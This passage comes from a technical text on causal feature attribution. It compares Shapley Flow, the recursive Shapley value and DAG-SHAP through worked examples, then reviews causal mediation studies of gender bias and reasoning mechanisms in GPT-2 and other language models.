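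Crediting each edge separately can also reveal effects that cancel. *Shapley Flow* averaged results for an income-prediction model over 1,000 people from a census dataset. SHAP and the asymmetric values ranked the features similarly, but the direct and indirect effects of age and sex had opposite signs.

A case from the health survey in which race changes from Black to white shows most clearly how much the credit depends on the graph's arrows. Race gets −0.06 from independent SHAP and −0.24 as an asymmetric value. The difference comes from its assumed effects on blood pressure, serum magnesium and blood protein. The evidence for the magnesium effect is that changing race from Black to white in the fitted model raises magnesium by 0.07 milliequivalents per litre on average. This is a pattern in observed data, and drawing an arrow from race to magnesium assumes that it is causal. If the pattern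 came from differences in diet or income that the graph leaves out, the model's prediction would be the same, but the credit would belong elsewhere.

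## One prediction under different causal graphs and rules for sharing credit

Every number in the health survey depends on which arrows go into the graph and which rule averages over the orders. A case with four variables lets us change one of these while keeping the other fixed. Let X2 = X1 + N2, where N2 is a noise node, and let a model predict Y = max(X1, X2). X1 and N2 both go from 0 to 1, so X2 and Y both go from 0 to 2. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) use this case in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* to argue for their own rule.

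Since N2 is never negative here, X2 is never smaller than X1, and Y is X1 + N2. Each source therefore adds 1 to Y, whichever changes first. Assigning credit to the arrows further down is harder.

Three routes lead to the output:

- T: X1 → X2 → Y
- D: X1 → Y
- N: N2 → X2 → Y

Depth-first search keeps T and D next to each other, because both start at X1, so Shapley Flow averages over four orders.

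| Order | Change from T | Change from D | Change from N |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, D, N | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D, T, N | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| N, T, D | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| N, D, T | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | ¾ | ¼ | 1 |

The direct route X1 → Y gets credit only when it comes first, because in the other orders X2 has already reached at least 1 and the direct arrow can't raise the maximum. Shapley Flow therefore gives ¾ to X1 → X2, ¼ to X1 → Y and 1 to N2 → X2. X2 → Y belongs to two routes, so it gets ¾ + 1 = 7/4.

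### The recursive Shapley value

*Flow-based Attribution in Graphical Models* (Singal, Michailidis and Ng, 2021) introduced the recursive Shapley value, another rule that gives credit to arrows. It uses a separate Shapley game at each node, working down from the sources, instead of tracing routes. Singal and Michailidis later extended the rule to equations with noise.

An arrow can be on, in which case it transmits its parent's current value, or off, in which case it transmits the background value. The first game decides how much credit each source gets. Its players are the sources, and a coalition's value is the output when only those sources have changed and every arrow is on. At any later node j the players are the node's outgoing arrows, and the value of a coalition E is

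v_j(E) = the credit that node j would receive if, of its outgoing arrows, only those in E were on

Each arrow's credit is its Shapley value in this game. The rule is recursive because computing v_j(E) requires replaying the games further up the graph with some of j's arrows turned off.

In the max example, the first game gives X1 and N2 a credit of 1 each. At X1, the next game has two players. If only X1 → X2 is on, X1 adds 1 to the output both before and after N2 changes, so the value is 1. If only X1 → Y is on, the output is max(X1, N2). X1 then adds 1 if it changes first and nothing if it changes second, so the value is ½. With both arrows on, the value is 1 again. The Shapley values are

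- X1 → X2: ½ · 1 + ½ · (1 − ½) = ¾
- X1 → Y: ½ · ½ + ½ · (1 − 1) = ¼

N2 and X2 have one outgoing arrow each, so each arrow gets all the credit its node receives, which is 1 for N2 and 7/4 for X2. All four numbers match Shapley Flow's.

Singal and Michailidis prove that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms. One is conservation of flow, which Shapley Flow also satisfies. The other three are Shapley's symmetry, null-player and linearity axioms, applied separately at each node to a game whose players are the node's outgoing arrows.

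If all the equations are linear with zero-mean noise, no games are necessary. Write ΔX_j for the change in X_j, a_jk for the coefficient of X_j in the equation for X_k, and T_k for the effect on Y of raising X_k by one unit. Then

credit of j → k = ΔX_j · a_jk · T_k

Sewall Wright's method of path coefficients, developed about a century ago, calculates an arrow's contribution by multiplying the coefficients along each path that uses the arrow and adding the products. Pearl's path-specific effects and Shapley Flow give the same result.

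When the equations are nonlinear, path-specific effects can add up to more than the total effect. Singal and Michailidis made up a model of the chance that a person earns above some threshold, with race, age and sex as sources and education, marital status and working hours as intermediate variables. For a 40-year-old, changing both race and sex from 0 to 1 raises the chance from 0.46 to 0.89, an increase of 0.43. The path-specific effects add up to 0.54, while the credits under the recursive Shapley value add up to 0.43. Of this, 0.20 goes to the direct arrow from race and 0.19 to the direct arrow from sex. These two arrows represent open discrimination in the example.

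The excess has the same cause as in the smoke alarm with OR wiring. The income equation is an S-shaped curve that is steep near 0.46 and flatter near 0.89. Each path-specific effect starts from the steep part, as if nothing else had changed.

In the worst case, the number of operations in the recursion grows exponentially with the number of arrows, so Singal and Michailidis estimate the credits by sampling. For one arrow, 900 samples took about 90 seconds in a graph with three layers of seven nodes and around seven hours in a graph with five such layers.

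### Where the two flow rules disagree

The rules give different results when a node passes through an intermediate value that neither the baseline nor the input being explained would produce. Suppose A and B both go from 0 to 1 and M = A + B, so M is 1 when only one of them has changed. Let P be 1 if M is at least 1 and 0 otherwise, let Q be 1 if M is at least 2 and 0 otherwise, and let Y = P·Q. The output goes from 0 to 1, and all the credit passes through M, but the rules divide it differently between P and Q.

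Under Shapley Flow, A or B arrives first and raises M to 1. M passes this value to both its children, which switches P on but leaves Q off. When the second source arrives, M becomes 2, Q switches on and the output rises. This happens in every order, so M → Q gets a credit of 1 and M → P gets 0.

The recursive Shapley value treats an arrow as on or off for the whole comparison. With M → P off, P keeps its background value of 0, and so does the output. Turning off M → Q likewise keeps Q and the output at 0. Both arrows are necessary, so each gets ½.

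The second answer is better here. Without M → P the output would have stayed at 0, yet Shapley Flow gives this arrow no credit. The arrow loses its credit because M temporarily equals 1, a value it has in neither the background nor the foreground. M takes that value only because the algorithm changes A and B one at a time. If A and B really did change one after the other, Shapley Flow's account would make more sense, since P would already be on when the decisive change came.

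### DAG-SHAP and its case against Shapley Flow

Sun and colleagues call their rule DAG-SHAP, after the directed acyclic graph, which has arrows and no loops. It also gives credit to arrows, but without noise nodes. Switching on an arrow fixes the value it transmits at the parent's observed foreground value, without changing the parent's other arrows. The rule averages over every order in which the arrows entering a node come before the arrows leaving it. A feature's credit is the sum of the credit given to its outgoing arrows.

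In the max example, X1 → X2 has to come before X2 → Y, which leaves three orders. Starting with X1, X2 and the noise all at 0:

| Order | X1 → X2 | X1 → Y | X2 → Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 → X2, X1 → Y, X2 → Y | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X1 → X2, X2 → Y, X1 → Y | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X1 → Y, X1 → X2, X2 → Y | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | ⅔ | ⅓ | 1 |

The credit of X2 → Y is 1 instead of 7/4 because it covers only what X2 adds after X1 has influenced X2. As features, X1 and X2 each get a credit of 1.

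The paper gives different numbers, 3/2 for X1 and ½ for X2, and argues that X1 deserves more because it influences the output in two ways. But its table mixes two starting points. It sets the initial output to 0, as if the noise were 0, and then averages over noise that is uniform between 0 and 1. With X1 fixed at 1, the average output is 3/2, and the table counts all of that as an increase from 0. If we average over X1 and the noise from the start, the initial output is 1 and only 1 unit is left to share. (The table also gives 5/4 for the average output with only X1 → Y on, which should be 7/6.) The three arrows then get 4/9, 1/18 and ½, so each feature gets ½. The features tie under either starting point, as they should when Y is the sum of two parts that rise by the same amount.

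The paper's related criticism of causal Shapley values still holds after the correction. With the zero background, causal Shapley values give ½ to X1 and 3/2 to X2, because setting X2 to 2 before X1 has changed gives X2 credit for what it inherited from X1.

Sun and colleagues raise two main objections to Shapley Flow. One is that its scores for features don't add up to the total. That is true if we add up all the nodes. In the max example, X1 gets 1, X2 gets 7/4 and N2 gets 1, which add up to 15/4 instead of 2. But this sum counts the same credit again at each node it passes through. Shapley Flow's credit is guaranteed to add up to the total only across a cut. In this example, the arrows crossing a cut just after the sources carry ¾ + ¼ + 1 = 2, and those crossing a cut just before the output carry ¼ + 7/4 = 2. Readers who want a single list of scores that adds up to the total can use the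 sources, X1 and N2, which get 1 each.

The other objection is that intermediate variables get no credit of their own, because only nodes without incoming arrows can add anything new to the graph. The noise nodes in *Shapley Flow* have no incoming arrows, and here N2 receives the credit that DAG-SHAP gives to X2. The objection is stronger against the recursive Shapley value as Singal and Michailidis define it, since they average over the noise instead of letting it change between background and foreground. Their rule works just as well if the analyst makes the noise a source, as in the calculation above.

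DAG-SHAP has a practical advantage over Shapley Flow because it needs only the distribution of each feature given its parents. Shapley Flow has to reconstruct a noise value for every person, which requires an extra assumption about how the noise enters the equation.

Sun and colleagues tested their rule on one synthetic and two real datasets. In the synthetic dataset, X1 and X2 are independent, X3 and X4 each equal X1 + X2 plus noise, and the target is X1·X3 + X2·X4. The real datasets cover incomes in a census and the wages of young men. As a benchmark, they split each feature with several outgoing arrows into copies with one arrow each, computed asymmetric Shapley values for the copies, and added up the values for each feature. The table gives the mean absolute error against this benchmark, first for a neural network and then for an XGBoost model.

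| Method | Synthetic | Census | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAG-SHAP | 6.84 / 4.21 | 0.12 / 0.40 | 0.08 / 0.05 |
| Independent SHAP | 19.80 / 21.30 | 0.29 / 0.59 | 0.27 / 0.58 |
| On-manifold SHAP | 31.02 / 32.15 | 0.61 / 1.59 | 2.44 / 0.67 |
| Causal Shapley values | 58.75 / 33.98 | 0.21 / 0.52 | 0.52 / 0.41 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | 78.92 / 94.09 | 0.63 / 2.11 | 1.76 / 0.95 |

DAG-SHAP was almost certain to do best in this experiment, because the benchmark is DAG-SHAP computed by another route. Once every copy has a single arrow, ordering the copies so that causes come first is the same as ordering the arrows as DAG-SHAP does. In the max example, the split graph has the same three orders as the table above. The experiment therefore confirms that the code works, but not that these are the right shares. It also omits the two most similar methods, Shapley Flow and the recursive Shapley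 value. Sun and colleagues excluded them because, they said, every feature in these datasets has an influence of its own, but noise nodes would have handled that.

### Missing and reversed arrows

An analyst who applies Shapley Flow to the max example but overlooks the arrow from X1 to X2 would use a flat graph, in which X1 goes from 0 to 1 and X2 from 0 to 2. If X1 changes first, each variable adds 1 to the output. If X2 changes first, it adds 2 and X1 adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives ½ for X1 and 3/2 for X2.

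The analyst could instead draw the arrow backwards, from X2 to X1. If X1 and N2 are independent and have the same distribution, the best prediction of X1 from X2 is X2/2. The new equation is then X1 = X2/2 + R, where the noise R is the prediction error. R is 0 in the background and 1 − 2/2 = 0 in the foreground, so X2 gets all the credit.

| Graph | Credit that starts at X1 or its noise | Credit that starts at X2 or its noise |
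|---|---|---|
| X1 → X2 | 1 | 1 |
| No arrow between them | ½ | 3/2 |
| X2 → X1 | 0 | 2 |

All three rows have the same model, two inputs, prediction and total of 2, so checking that the credits add up can't show which graph is wrong. More data may not help either. If X1 and N2 are normally distributed with equal variance, R is independent of X2, so the reversed graph fits any amount of observational data exactly as well as the original.

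The published tests of these rules don't address this problem. Sun and colleagues build their benchmark from the same graph that DAG-SHAP uses, and *Shapley Flow* does likewise with its own method's graph in its tests on linear models. Singal and Michailidis assume throughout that the graph is known and leave finding it to the field of causal discovery.

*Shapley Flow* defends requiring a graph on the grounds that methods such as SHAP already make causal assumptions, and a drawn graph at least makes them visible. This is fair, since independent SHAP assumes the flat graph in the second row. But visible assumptions can still be wrong, and an analyst who doesn't know the direction of an arrow has to choose one anyway. The paper leaves open whether the method could work with a partly known graph. Asymmetric Shapley values require only the causal orderings that the analyst is sure of. A user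 of Shapley Flow could also compute the credits under every plausible graph and report the range. In this example X1's share would range from 0 to 1, which is wide but accurately reflects the uncertainty about the graph.

### Grouping features under a common parent

Even a correct arrow can change credits that seem unrelated to it. Let Y = A1 OR A2 OR B, with all three inputs going from 0 to 1. The first input to change sets the output to 1 and gets all the credit for that order. A flat graph allows six orders, and each input comes first in two of them, so each gets ⅓.

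If we add a parent, A, that sets both A1 and A2, depth-first search has to finish both of A's children before it moves on. This rules out the two orders with B in the middle. In the remaining four, B comes first twice, and A1 and A2 once each. A1 and A2 therefore get ¼ each, and B's credit rises to ½ even though B and the model's formula haven't changed.

The recursive Shapley value gives the same shares. DAG-SHAP shifts them in the opposite direction. The grouped graph has five arrows and 30 permitted orders. The arrow B → Y comes first in only 6 of them, while A → A1 and A → A2 come first in 12 each, because another arrow has to follow each of them. So A gets 4/5 and B gets 1/5. Under this rule, a feature can get more credit just by having more arrows below it.

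Boundary consistency allows such changes because it compares cuts through *one* graph, and the flat graph and the grouped graph each satisfy it. It rules out changes from added detail only when that detail is on the model side of a cut. The parent A is on the data side, where it changes which orders are possible.

Some details can be added to a causal graph without changing how credit is shared. In an example that Singal and Michailidis take from the literature on causation, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Either rock would shatter it, but Suzy's arrives first. In a simple graph, two arrows lead from the throws to the bottle, and each child gets ½. A finer graph adds a node for each rock hitting the bottle, and an arrow by which Suzy's hit prevents Billy's. Each child still gets ½, because the new nodes all come after the throws.

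This matters in practice because the choice of group nodes, such as those in the health survey graph, is often subjective. If blood pressure acts as a single cause, it seems reasonable that measuring it twice shouldn't double its share, and grouping the two readings prevents that. If the readings reflect separate processes, the flat graph is fairer. The axioms don't determine which description is correct.

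### Apportioning an outcome or predicting an intervention

All the rules in this section require credits to add up to the change in the output, at least across a cut. The effects of interventions generally don't add up this way, which leads to a deeper disagreement about what explanations are for.

*Shapley Flow* recommends its credits partly as information about "what would happen if a single causal link breaks". We can check this in the max example. Start from the foreground and break one arrow at a time, so that the receiving node goes back to using the background value:

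| Arrow | Shapley Flow credit | Fall in Y if the arrow breaks |
|---|---|---|
| N2 → X2 | 1 | 1 |
| X1 → X2 | ¾ | 1 |
| X1 → Y | ¼ | 0 |
| X2 → Y | 7/4 | 1 |

Only one of the four credits predicts the result. All four would in a linear system, but Shapley values are unnecessary there.

Singal and Michailidis avoid this mistake. They say they want to apportion an outcome after the fact, as a court might, and that predicting the effect of interventions is a different task. If a court orders two polluters to pay for one clean-up, their shares must add up to the bill, even if either polluter alone would have caused all the damage.

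Sun and colleagues make a similar distinction with a medical example. A model predicts the risk of a heart attack from body-mass index and sleep. On average, each unit of body-mass index adds 1 percentage point and each lost hour of sleep adds 2. A patient whose body-mass index is 5 units higher than the baseline person's and who sleeps 2 hours less should have a risk 9 points higher, but the model's prediction is 11 points higher. The average effects don't determine how to divide the 11 points, so Sun and colleagues call for a local method, which might assign 6.5 to body-mass index and 4.5 to sleep.

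Suppose that for this patient the extra weight alone would add 5 points and the short sleep alone 4. Together they add 11, and the Shapley value splits the 2 points of interaction equally, so weight gets 6 and sleep gets 5. If the model has the causes right, losing the weight would lower the risk by 7 points, and sleeping normally would lower it by 6. These reductions add up to 13 rather than 11 because they aren't shares of the total. A doctor who used the Shapley values to predict them would underestimate both.

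Not everyone accepts that shares should add up, even when apportioning blame. Singal and Michailidis discuss Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern's degree of responsibility. A cause's degree is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. If a candidate wins 3–0, one other vote would have to change before any single vote became decisive, so each voter has a degree of ½. In a 2–1 win, each of the two supporters has a degree of 1. This captures the idea that a voter matters more in a close election, but the degrees add up to 3/2 in the first case and 2 in the second.

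Singal and Michailidis object that such totals can also shrink toward 0. If Suzy throws first and k − 1 others throw with her, the finer graph gives Suzy a degree of 1/k and everyone else 0. The total therefore falls as more people throw, even though the bottle still breaks. This is a problem if one uses the measure to divide a fixed total among people. But Chockler and Halpern had remarked that "degree of criticality" might be a better name. The measure describes how close the outcome came to depending on one person, so its values need not add up to a fixed total.

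Other rules also give scores that add up to the total, which weakens this property as an argument for Shapley values. *ESENSC* (Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues, 2026) proposes one that takes much less computation. For each player, the rule averages the effect of adding only that player to the empty set and the effect of removing only that player from the full set. It then adds the same amount to the score of every player with at least one nonzero effect, so that the scores sum to the total. With n players, this takes 2n + 2 evaluations instead of 2ⁿ.

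In the 2–1 election, with all voters undecided in the background, the Shapley values are ⅔ for each supporter and −⅓ for the opponent. *ESENSC*'s rule gives ½, ½ and 0. Both sets of values add up to 1, so the case for Shapley values has to rest on their other axioms and on the coalitions they take into account. The Shapley value is more informative here because the opponent's vote would have blocked a win if only one supporter had voted. For the alarm that needs two of three detectors, *ESENSC*'s rule cannot assign credit, since inserting or removing a single detector never changes the result. Hiraki and colleagues accept such gaps in exchange for speed, and report close agreement with exact SHAP on ordinary prediction tasks.

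The Shapley values also depend on the background. If the opponent in the 2–1 election has already voted, so that only the two supporters change from undecided, the values become ½, ½ and 0. Critics have long complained that there are many ways to choose a background, or a whole reference distribution, and no agreement about which is correct. *Shapley Explanations* replies that the question being asked should determine the choice. It distinguishes explanations of a model from explanations of the world, and notes that much of the literature assumes one without recognising the other.

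*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) covers do-Shapley values, which are like causal Shapley values but explain the outcome itself instead of a model's prediction. The two can give opposite answers about the same feature. If a model forecasts storms from a barometer's needle, causal Shapley values give the needle credit for the forecast, but do-Shapley values give it none for the storm.

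## Gender bias in GPT-2: neurons and attention heads as mediators

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) brought causal mediation analysis to language models with a study of gender bias, *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They treated the neurons and attention heads of GPT-2 as mediators between a prompt and the model's next word. Unlike in the health survey, the causal graph was already known, because the model's architecture determines it. The difficulty was finding which of several thousand components carry the effect.

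### From "nurse" to "man"

For the prompt "The nurse said that", the researchers compare the probabilities that GPT-2 gives to "he" and "she" as the next word. Their measure of bias is a ratio:

y = p(he) / p(she)

In general, the numerator is the probability of the continuation that goes against the stereotype. A ratio of 1 means no preference, and a ratio below 1 means the stereotypical continuation is more likely. The original prompt is the background. In the foreground, "man" replaces "nurse". For a stereotypically male profession such as "doctor", the replacement is "woman" and the ratio is p(she)/p(he).

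| Prompt | p(he) | p(she) | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse said that | 3.1% | 22.4% | 0.14 |
| The man said that | 31.5% | 2.4% | 13.1 |

The total effect is the relative change in this ratio:

Total effect = y(man) / y(nurse) − 1 = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

(Without rounding the two ratios first, it is 93.8.)

Vig and colleagues divide by the starting ratio because the ratios vary so much between prompts. The resulting effect has no upper limit but can't go below −1, so the change from "man" back to "nurse" has an effect of only −0.99.

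The total effect also wouldn't be zero in an unbiased model. If "he" and "she" were equally likely after "nurse", y(nurse) would be 1 and the total effect would still be 12.1, because "he" is the correct pronoun for "man". The measure and the indirect effects that use it therefore mix the stereotype about nurses with ordinary knowledge of what "man" means. A neuron with a large indirect effect may only encode that the subject is male.

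### One neuron, one head

Here, a neuron is a single number in a token's vector at a given layer, where layer 0 is the word embeddings (the vectors that enter the network). To measure a neuron's indirect effect, the researchers use activation patching: they run the model on "The nurse said that" but replace the neuron's value at "nurse" with its value at "man" from "The man said that". To measure the direct effect, they run the model on the "man" prompt but give the neuron its value from the "nurse" prompt.

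- Natural indirect effect = y(nurse, neuron as for man) / y(nurse) − 1
- Natural direct effect = y(man, neuron as for nurse) / y(nurse) − 1

For example, if inserting the neuron's value raised the ratio from 0.140 to 0.147, the neuron's indirect effect would be 0.05. The published effects are averages over many prompts.

The analysis of attention heads requires longer prompts, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" fits the nurse, and "was screaming" fits the farmer. For these prompts, the measure is p(was screaming)/p(was caring), and the foreground prompt has "he" in place of "she".

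The mediator is one head's attention weights from the pronoun to the earlier words, which determine how much the head takes from each word. The experiment replaces these weights but not the content that the head moves. Even if we replace the weights of all the heads at once, the new pronoun can still affect the output through its own embedding, which counts as a direct effect.

### Prompts, models and total effects

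The neuron experiments combine 17 sentence templates with 169 professions, which gives 2,873 prompts. The attention experiments use sentences with ambiguous pronouns from two existing datasets, Winobias (160 suitable prompts in its development set) and Winogender (44).

| Model | Parameters | Layers × heads per layer | Winobias | Winogender | Professions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 distilled | 82 million | 6 × 12 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 130.9 |
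| GPT-2 small | 117 million | 12 × 12 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 112.3 |
| GPT-2 medium | 345 million | 24 × 16 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 116.0 |
| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 36 × 20 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 96.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,558 million | 48 × 25 | 1.05 | 0.34 | 225.2 |

The last three columns give the total effects. A copy of GPT-2 small with random weights had effects of only 0.07, 0.05 and 0.12, so nearly all of the effect on the professions prompts comes from training.

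The Winobias and Winogender figures exclude every prompt with a negative total effect and the lowest quarter of those with a positive one. For GPT-2 small, this leaves 87 of the 160 Winobias prompts. Including all 160 lowers the total effect from 0.25 to 0.12 for GPT-2 small and from 0.12 to 0.01 for the distilled model.

Vig and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to gender bias, but the size of the increase depends on the measure. On Winobias, the effect grows almost ninefold from the smallest model to the largest. An alternative measure in their appendix, the total variation distance between the two pairs of probabilities, ranks the models in the same order but rises only from 0.36 to 0.46.

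They also report much larger effects for stereotypically female professions than for male ones (129 versus 15 in GPT-2 small). These labels are probably swapped, because the overall average of 112 requires the group with the larger effect to supply about 85% of the prompts. Their list has 122 male professions and 26 female ones, excluding words like "actress" that specify a gender.

### Ten heads out of 144

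A few heads in the middle layers of GPT-2 small have much larger indirect effects than the rest. The top three are heads 8 and 10 in layer 5 and head 6 in layer 4. In the example about the nurse and the farmer, head 10 attends to the stereotypical candidate, head 8 to the words just after it, and head 6 in layer 4 to the other candidate.

The researchers wanted to find out how many heads they had to replace together to match the effect of replacing all 144. There are over 700 trillion ways to choose 10 heads, so they used two shortcuts. The *top-k* method measures each head alone and takes the k strongest. The *greedy* method starts with the strongest head and then repeatedly adds whichever head raises the joint effect most. According to their conference paper, *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, the computation required grows with the number of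 heads n for top-k and with n times k for greedy.

Top-k selection can pick several heads that do the same job. Greedy selection avoids this, but it can miss a pair of heads that have an effect only together, since neither looks useful alone. For some kinds of function, greedy selection is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible result, but that guarantee doesn't apply here because adding a head can lower the effect.

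Ten heads were enough to match the joint effect of all 144, and the first six chosen by greedy selection were all in layers 4 and 5. Vig and colleagues found that many heads reduce the effect, so ten heads can match the full set partly because the contributions of the other 134 cancel.

Replacing the top 4% of neurons had the same effect as replacing all of them, and 57% of these top neurons were in the embeddings and the first layer. The experiment's design favours early layers. The two prompts differ in one word, so replacing that word's whole embedding is the same as changing the word, and produces the total effect on its own. By the later layers, attention heads have already copied information about the profession to other positions, so replacing neurons at the profession's own position can't change those copies.

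Other methods identify different components. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes a study that masked GPT-2's attention heads and found that those with a strong influence on gender bias were mostly in the last four layers. The findings need not conflict, because masking a head removes its whole contribution, while Vig and colleagues changed only its attention weights from one pronoun.

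The result can also depend on how the output is scored. BERT, another language model, fills in gaps instead of continuing a text, so there are several ways to compute its probability for a phrase like "was caring". Across six of these methods, the total effect for the large version of BERT ranged from 0.30 to 0.95. The indirect effects clustered in a few heads under one method but not under another.

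### Why direct and indirect effects nearly add up

For each of the ten strongest heads in GPT-2 small, the direct and indirect effects add up to roughly the total effect. The same holds when the weights of all the heads change together. The researchers call this surprising, since the effects need not add up in a nonlinear network.

The sum is exact for a prompt if

y(he) − y(he, weights as for she) = y(she, weights as for he) − y(she)

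The left side is the restoring effect and the right side is the inserting effect, so the condition is that the interaction term is zero. Vig and colleagues divided both sides by y(she) and plotted one against the other for every head and Winobias prompt. The best-fitting line had a slope of 1.04, an intercept of 0.00 and an R² of 0.78. The two effects are almost equal on average, but they can differ noticeably for a particular head and prompt.

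This plot is better evidence than the sums for the top ten heads. A reviewer of the paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2020) noticed that the direct effects for these heads are much larger than the indirect ones. If changing a head barely affects the output, its direct effect is already close to the total effect, so the sum will be close too, even if the interaction is as large as the indirect effect.

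Dividing by the starting ratio rescales both sides of the equation equally, so it doesn't create the additivity. But influences on a ratio may well multiply. Suppose the indirect route multiplies y by 1 + a and the direct route by 1 + b. The total effect is then a + b + ab. With a = 0.05 and b = 0.20, the extra term ab is 0.01, which would be hard to notice in an average. With a = b = 9, the total effect is 99, while the two effects add up to only 18.

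GPT-2 small's total effect on Winobias is 0.25, so the sum of the effects through the two routes would be close to the total whether the routes add or multiply. The professions prompts have effects large enough to distinguish the two cases, but their direct effect is zero by construction when all the neurons change together. The additivity was therefore found only for these prompts, this measure and these mediators.

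Vaidvanathan and colleagues attribute the good fit to the small difference between the prompts, which limits the size of the interaction. That can't be the whole explanation. When they ranked GPT-2 small's heads by inserting effect and by restoring effect, the rank correlation was almost perfect for subject-verb agreement but only 0.603 for gender bias, although the prompts differ in a single word in both tasks. The fit can be good despite a mediocre rank correlation because a ranking counts the order of the many weak heads as much as that of the few strong ones.

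### Adding up the effects of many components

We can also add up the indirect effects of all the components, each measured separately, and compare the sum with the effect of changing them all at once. Either kind of additivity can hold without the other. Suppose X sets M1, M1 sets M2 and M2 sets Y, each an exact copy of the one before, so the total effect is 1. Each mediator has an indirect effect of 1 and a direct effect of 0, which add up to the total effect. But the indirect effects of the two mediators add up to 2, because the same change passes through both.

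On Winobias, the sum of the attention heads' separate effects differed from their joint effect by 0.7% to 11.3%, depending on the model. Vig and colleagues infer that the heads work mostly independently. The two values could also be close because double counting along chains of heads and reinforcement between heads cancelled each other out.

For neurons, the two numbers are far apart:

| | Distilled | Small | Medium | Large | XL |
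|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of separate indirect effects | 6.8 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| Effect of changing all neurons together | 130.9 | 112.3 | 116.0 | 96.9 | 225.2 |

The researchers call this synergy, but much of the gap may come from the ratio scale. Suppose 100 neurons each multiply the ratio by 1.05. Their separate effects add up to 100 × 0.05 = 5. Together they multiply the ratio by 1.05¹⁰⁰ ≈ 131.5, an effect of 130.5, even though no neuron's factor depends on the others. On a natural-log scale, each neuron adds 0.0488 and all 100 together add 4.88, so the joint effect equals the sum of the separate effects.

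Logarithms are a natural choice here because the log of p(he)/p(she) is the difference between the two words' logits. For GPT-2 small, the log of 1 + 112.3 is 4.7, close to the sum of 4.0. For GPT-2 XL, the gap is larger, 5.4 against 2.9, so real synergy could explain more of it. This check is rough because the published figures are averages over prompts, and the log of an average is higher than the average of the logs.

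*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) handles such gaps differently, using a decomposition from statistics. The total effect equals the direct effect, plus one indirect effect for each mediator, plus a separate mutual term for the remainder. A Shapley value would instead divide that remainder among the mediators.

### All the routes after a component

The indirect effect of a component is also a single number that combines the effects of every route from that component to the output. When the weights of head 10 in layer 5 change, the head adds a different vector to the residual stream, which can affect the output directly, through later MLP layers, or through later heads. If one route raises the ratio and another lowers it, the head can seem unimportant, just as the pavement did in the sprinkler example when its two incoming effects cancelled.

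Shapley Flow would assign separate credit to each of the head's outgoing arrows. Vig and colleagues didn't divide the effect this way, but they named path-specific effects as a promising next step. Later researchers measured such effects with path patching to trace how GPT-2 small predicts the right name.

### The same design in larger models

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, considered it impractical to measure every neuron in models with billions of parameters, so they used whole MLP and attention blocks at each token as mediators. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, they inserted activations from one arithmetic question into another. The MLP blocks around layer 20 had a large effect at the last token when the two questions had different answers. The effect was much smaller when the numbers differed but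 the answer was the same, as with 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Those blocks therefore seem to carry the result rather than the numbers in the question.

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) made different use of prompts that share an answer. They gave Llama 3 70B two complete word patterns and an unfinished third. In one prompt, every pattern repeats its first word at the end (ABA), and the last begins "fish, moon". In the other, every pattern repeats its second word (ABB), and the last begins "moon, fish", so the correct answer to both is "fish".

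The researchers insert one head's output from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt. The answer should stay the same if the head carries the word "fish", but change to "moon" if it carries the abstract instruction to repeat the second word. The score is the change in logit(moon) − logit(fish). The indirect effect would be e^score − 1 on Vig's scale.

This design makes the direct and indirect effects as far from additive as they can be. Suppose a set of heads carried the rule completely, and let Y be 1 if the answer is "moon" and 0 if it is "fish":

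| Last pattern | Rule carried by the heads | Answer | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| fish, moon | repeat the first word | fish | 0 |
| fish, moon | repeat the second word (inserted) | moon | 1 |
| moon, fish | repeat the first word (restored) | moon | 1 |
| moon, fish | repeat the second word | fish | 0 |

The direct and indirect effects are both 1, but the interaction is −2, so the total effect is 0. A researcher who looked first for a total effect would conclude that there was nothing to explain. Yang and colleagues report only the inserting effect, the one that answers their question.

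They found three groups of heads. Early heads convert words into roles such as A and B, middle-layer heads predict the next role, and late heads retrieve the word that fills it. To find the late group, they used two prompts that had the same rule but swapped the words of the last pattern.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) had pointed out in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* that Vig and colleagues never tested whether their indirect effects reflect the model accurately. Yang and colleagues did run a check, disabling the heads in order of their scores on new prompts, and the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they instead disabled the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to remove almost all of them to get the same result.

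Newer work suggests that effects are often, but not always, concentrated in a few heads. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) studies a task in which the model must recall which attribute belongs to which entity. Two heads in the first layer account for most of the effect for finding the right slot, but the effect for retrieving the word from that slot is spread over layers 2 to 6.

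A few attention heads may be decisive when a model answers directly but not when it reasons first. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) applied mediation analysis to models that process both images and text. In one of these models, Gemma-4-26B, disabling the three strongest heads for relations reduced the accuracy of direct answers to chance. With those heads still disabled, the model got 100% right when it wrote out its reasoning before answering.

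## Recall of facts in GPT models: what causal tracing locates

GPT-2 XL completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the components that supply this answer. Their method, causal tracing, treats parts of the model as mediators, as Vig and colleagues did, but scrambles the subject's name with random noise instead of swapping one word for another.

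### Three runs

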